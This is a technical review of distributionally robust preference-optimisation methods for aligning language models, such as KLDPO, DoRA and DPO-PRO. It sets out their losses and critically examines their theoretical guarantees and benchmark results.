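Developers often tune a language model on comparisons. Each consists of a prompt x, a response y⁺ that someone preferred and a response y⁻ that they rejected. One approach trains a separate reward model on these comparisons, then trains the language model π to maximise

expected reward − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model. The best π is an exponential tilt of π₀, so the reward can be written in terms of π itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to skip the reward model. It assumes that the odds of preferring one response to another are the exponential of the difference in their rewards, and it minimises the loss

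ℓ = log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = β·[ log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ].

Training lowers the loss by making the preferred response more likely, and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model.

Robust versions add a second KL term that does an entirely different job.

| | Limit on the tuned model | Limit on the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | KL(π‖π₀) | KL(Q‖P) |
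| What it compares | Responses of the tuned and starting models | Worst-case and recorded preference data |
| Setting | β | ρ, or a fixed τ |
| Effect of a lower setting | The model can move further | A lower ρ weakens the adversary, a lower τ strengthens it |

The temperature and β interact because β affects how much the losses differ between pairs. At the start of training π equals π₀, so every pair has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693 and the adversary cannot raise the average loss by reweighting them. Suppose training then raises the log of the ratio between the preferred and rejected responses' probabilities by 10 on one pair and leaves another unchanged. The two losses then differ by 0.38 at β = 0.1 but by only 0.049 at β = 0.01. The same temperature can therefore give a mild adversary at one β and an extreme one at another.

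### KLDPO

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) puts a KL ball around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and preference labels. Its method, KLDPO, minimises the worst-case DPO loss over that ball. The paper also introduces a Wasserstein version, WDPO, which penalises rapid changes in the loss as the text's numerical representation changes.

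KLDPO weights the pairs by exponential tilting. A training step has four parts:

1. Compute the DPO loss of every pair in the batch.
2. Collect the losses from all the processors that share the batch.
3. Weight each pair in proportion to exp((ℓ − average loss)/τ).
4. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss.

Subtracting the average loss has no effect if the program then rescales the weights to sum to one. Without rescaling, the weights sum to more than one (by Jensen's inequality), which makes the training steps larger.

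The procedure differs from the KL-ball formulation in two ways. It fixes τ instead of a radius, so the adversary's divergence changes during training. It also computes the weights within each batch, which caps the divergence at log 128 ≈ 4.9 nats in the larger experiments, where each batch has 128 pairs.

The ball around recorded data also covers fewer changes in preference than the ball in the theory. In the theory, either response to a prompt has some chance of being preferred, so the adversary can make a minority preference more common. In a data set with one label per pair, the adversary can't reverse any label. It can only give more weight to other pairs whose labels reflect the minority preference or a mistake.

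The theory covers models that compute each response's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features, and it assumes that the data cover every relevant direction in feature space under every distribution in the ball. The error in the estimated weights then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. On these bounds, halving the error takes 16 times as many pairs, rather than four times as many. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would give a faster rate.

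The constant in the bound is a more serious problem, because the required number of pairs grows with exp(L/τ), where L is the largest possible loss and τ is the lowest temperature allowed. L is at least log 2, so at τ = 0.005, a value used in the experiments, this factor is at least about 10⁶⁰. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for those runs.

### What the KLDPO experiments tested

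In the first experiment, Xu and colleagues tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write text expressing a mixture of fear and anger. A classifier scored the two emotions, and a formula combined the scores into preference labels. The training mixture was mostly fear, and the tests shifted it towards anger. DPO got much worse as the tests moved away from the training mixture, while KLDPO and WDPO stayed stable and did better than DPO under the shift.

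The second experiment used a Llama model with one billion parameters and a reward model that rates responses on 19 qualities, such as honesty and complexity. The researchers trained on labels from an equal mixture of two qualities and tested on five scores, three of which they had not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

In both experiments, the researchers created the shift artificially by changing the weights in a known scoring formula. This changes how likely each label is, and the theory's ball includes changes of this kind. The tests show that the method can help when preferences shift in this way, but they don't measure how far the tastes of real groups of users lie from the training data.

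The third experiment used larger models and a different kind of test. For each prompt, the model generated ten responses, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a training pair. The researchers then measured accuracy on six public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | 1B, DPO | 1B, KLDPO | 3B, DPO | 3B, KLDPO | 8B, DPO | 8B, KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
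| BBH (varied hard tasks) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

KLDPO's temperature τ was 0.05 for the 1B model, 0.005 for the 3B model and 0.01 for the 8B model. Nearly all of its advantage came from IFEval and MATH. On the other four benchmarks, the 8B model averaged 0.39 with either method, because KLDPO's gains on the others offset an 8-point drop on MuSR. At τ = 0.005, the drop was 10 points.

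On MATH, the 8B model tuned with DPO scored 3%, less than the 1B model's 8%, which suggests that DPO damaged an ability the larger model already had. KLDPO may simply have done less damage, rather than improved that ability. The comparison can't show which, because it has no scores for the untuned models. None of the six benchmarks measures whether a new group of people prefers the answers.

Xu and colleagues give no rule for choosing τ, and the values they report differ by a factor of 20. They used β = 0.01 for the Llama models, which makes differences in loss small. A pair whose loss is 0.049 higher than another's, as in the example above, gets 1.6 times the weight at τ = 0.1 and about 17,000 times the weight at τ = 0.005. At τ = 0.005, a few pairs could dominate each batch. The divergence the adversary reached would show whether this happened, but they report only τ.

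### A total variation ball for shifts in prompts

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, address a different shift, a change in what people ask the model about. They apply a total variation ball to reward model training, DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Their program computes the worst weights within each batch. In a batch of 100, a radius of 0.2 lets the adversary give the hardest example 21% of the weight, a KL divergence of 0.64 nats. At a radius of 1, the adversary puts all the weight on that example.

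In their main experiments, they trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on 400,000 comparisons. The second column of the table gives the reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. The other columns give scores for robust DPO on data like the training data and on two other sets.

| Radius | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, training distribution | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
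|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The best radius raised the reward model's score by 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors (0.4 and 0.5). Doubling that radius lowered the score by 12 points. The reasoning score rose more, from 66.8 to 71.4, but accuracy on the harder chat questions fell from 45.0 to 42.5. The breakdown of reasoning scores uses a single run for each radius, and the run at 0.4 did far better than the five-run average, so the breakdown is weak evidence about which kinds of reasoning improve.

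For DPO, the score on data like the training data kept rising as the radius grew to 1. Protection against shift can't explain this, because there was no shift. Concentrating on the hardest example in each batch may have helped for another reason, such as faster learning from difficult comparisons. If so, some of the improvement on the other two sets may also have little to do with robustness.

These test sets are at least real collections of prompts that the researchers did not build from the ball. But the best radius differed in every column, and the researchers identified it from the test scores. Someone who has to choose a radius before seeing the new prompts should expect a smaller gain. With PPO, a single run at a radius of 0.1 raised the RewardBench average from 48.7 to 52.3, while larger radii gave between 48.8 and 50.2.

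The theory for this method is also doubtful. Mandal and colleagues argue that the error from computing the worst case in batches of m examples shrinks roughly as 1/√m, whatever the data. This conflicts with Li's result that, with this kind of ball, no fixed sample size works for every reference distribution. If one example in a billion has a very high loss, a ball of radius 0.2 can give it a fifth of the weight, yet almost no batch will contain it.

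### Discounting examples that look wrong

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, start from the concern that a KL adversary favours bad data. Many training sets mix responses that people preferred with responses written by other language models. Their method, DoRA, trains a classifier to recognise the preferred kind and turns its output into a score h for each example. It then minimises

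τ·log E_P[exp(h·ℓ/τ)].

A high-loss example gets little extra weight if its score is low. The guarantee also changes, because the ball now limits the worst case of h·ℓ rather than the worst case of the loss itself.

The experiments separate the effect of the KL adversary from that of the score. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged a tuned seven-billion-parameter Mistral model's answers better than the reference answers. RRHF and LIRE are other training methods that learn from lists of responses, as does the version of DPO used here. The temperature was 1 throughout.

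| Method and task | Ordinary | KL adversary only | Score only | DoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, dialogue | 75.0% | 76.0% | 74.5% | 78.0% |
| RRHF, dialogue | 76.5% | 77.0% | 80.5% | 79.8% |
| LIRE, dialogue | 72.8% | 65.0% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
| DPO, summaries | 53.3% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| RRHF, summaries | 70.0% | 52.8% | 48.3% | 72.0% |
| LIRE, summaries | 82.5% | 70.0% | 78.3% | 81.0% |

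Using the KL adversary alone improved results by at most one point in three cases and worsened them by 8 to 17 points in the other three. The three methods have losses on different scales, so the same τ may have made the adversary much stronger for LIRE than for DPO. Tuning τ separately for each method might have reduced the drops.

DoRA did better than ordinary training in five of the six cases. In a separate test with ordinary pairs of responses, its gain over DPO was well within the variation between runs for Mistral (75.4% against 74.8%) and larger for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model (75.4% against 72.9%). These tests mainly concern flawed training data. The test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, so the results provide little evidence about how DoRA handles a change in users.

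### Limiting the adversary to preference labels

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that a ball around the whole joint distribution makes training too cautious because the adversary can emphasise unlikely prompts and responses. Their method, DPO-PRO, keeps the distribution of prompts and responses fixed. For each pair of responses, it estimates the share q of people who prefer the first and puts a chi-square ball of radius ρ around that estimate. If the model favours the first response, the adversary lowers the share to q − √(ρ·q(1 − q)), or to zero if that is negative. With q = 0.74 and ρ = 0.04, the share falls to 0.65.

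This formula takes almost no time to compute, and it makes the model less confident where people disagree. If a pair has only one label, q is 0 or 1 and the adversary can't change it. The method then reduces to ordinary DPO unless the user first softens the labels.

To test DPO-PRO, Kim and colleagues took preference shares from a reward model and mixed in flipped labels during training. They report that it handled noisy preferences better than ordinary DPO and earlier robust versions. Flipping labels changes the same part of the data that the adversary controls, but the adversary then moves it further from the truth. If the true share is 90% and a fifth of the labels are flipped, the training share is 74%, and the adversary lowers it to 65%. Any benefit must therefore come from something other than anticipating the shift, possibly less overfitting.

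*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) combines DRO with REBEL, an online training method. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) limits the adversary with separate radii for the mix of user groups, the prompts within each group and the preference labels. It uses total variation for the groups and Wasserstein balls for the prompts and labels, so the adversary can also alter the numerical representation of a prompt.

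Jian and Yang report that TPO matches or beats earlier robust methods under several kinds of shift. Separate radii let a developer allow for new topics without also assuming unreliable labels, but the developer must justify each radius. The method requires a group label for every example. Its error bound shrinks at the same slow rate as KLDPO's, but n is the size of the smallest group, however much data the other groups have.
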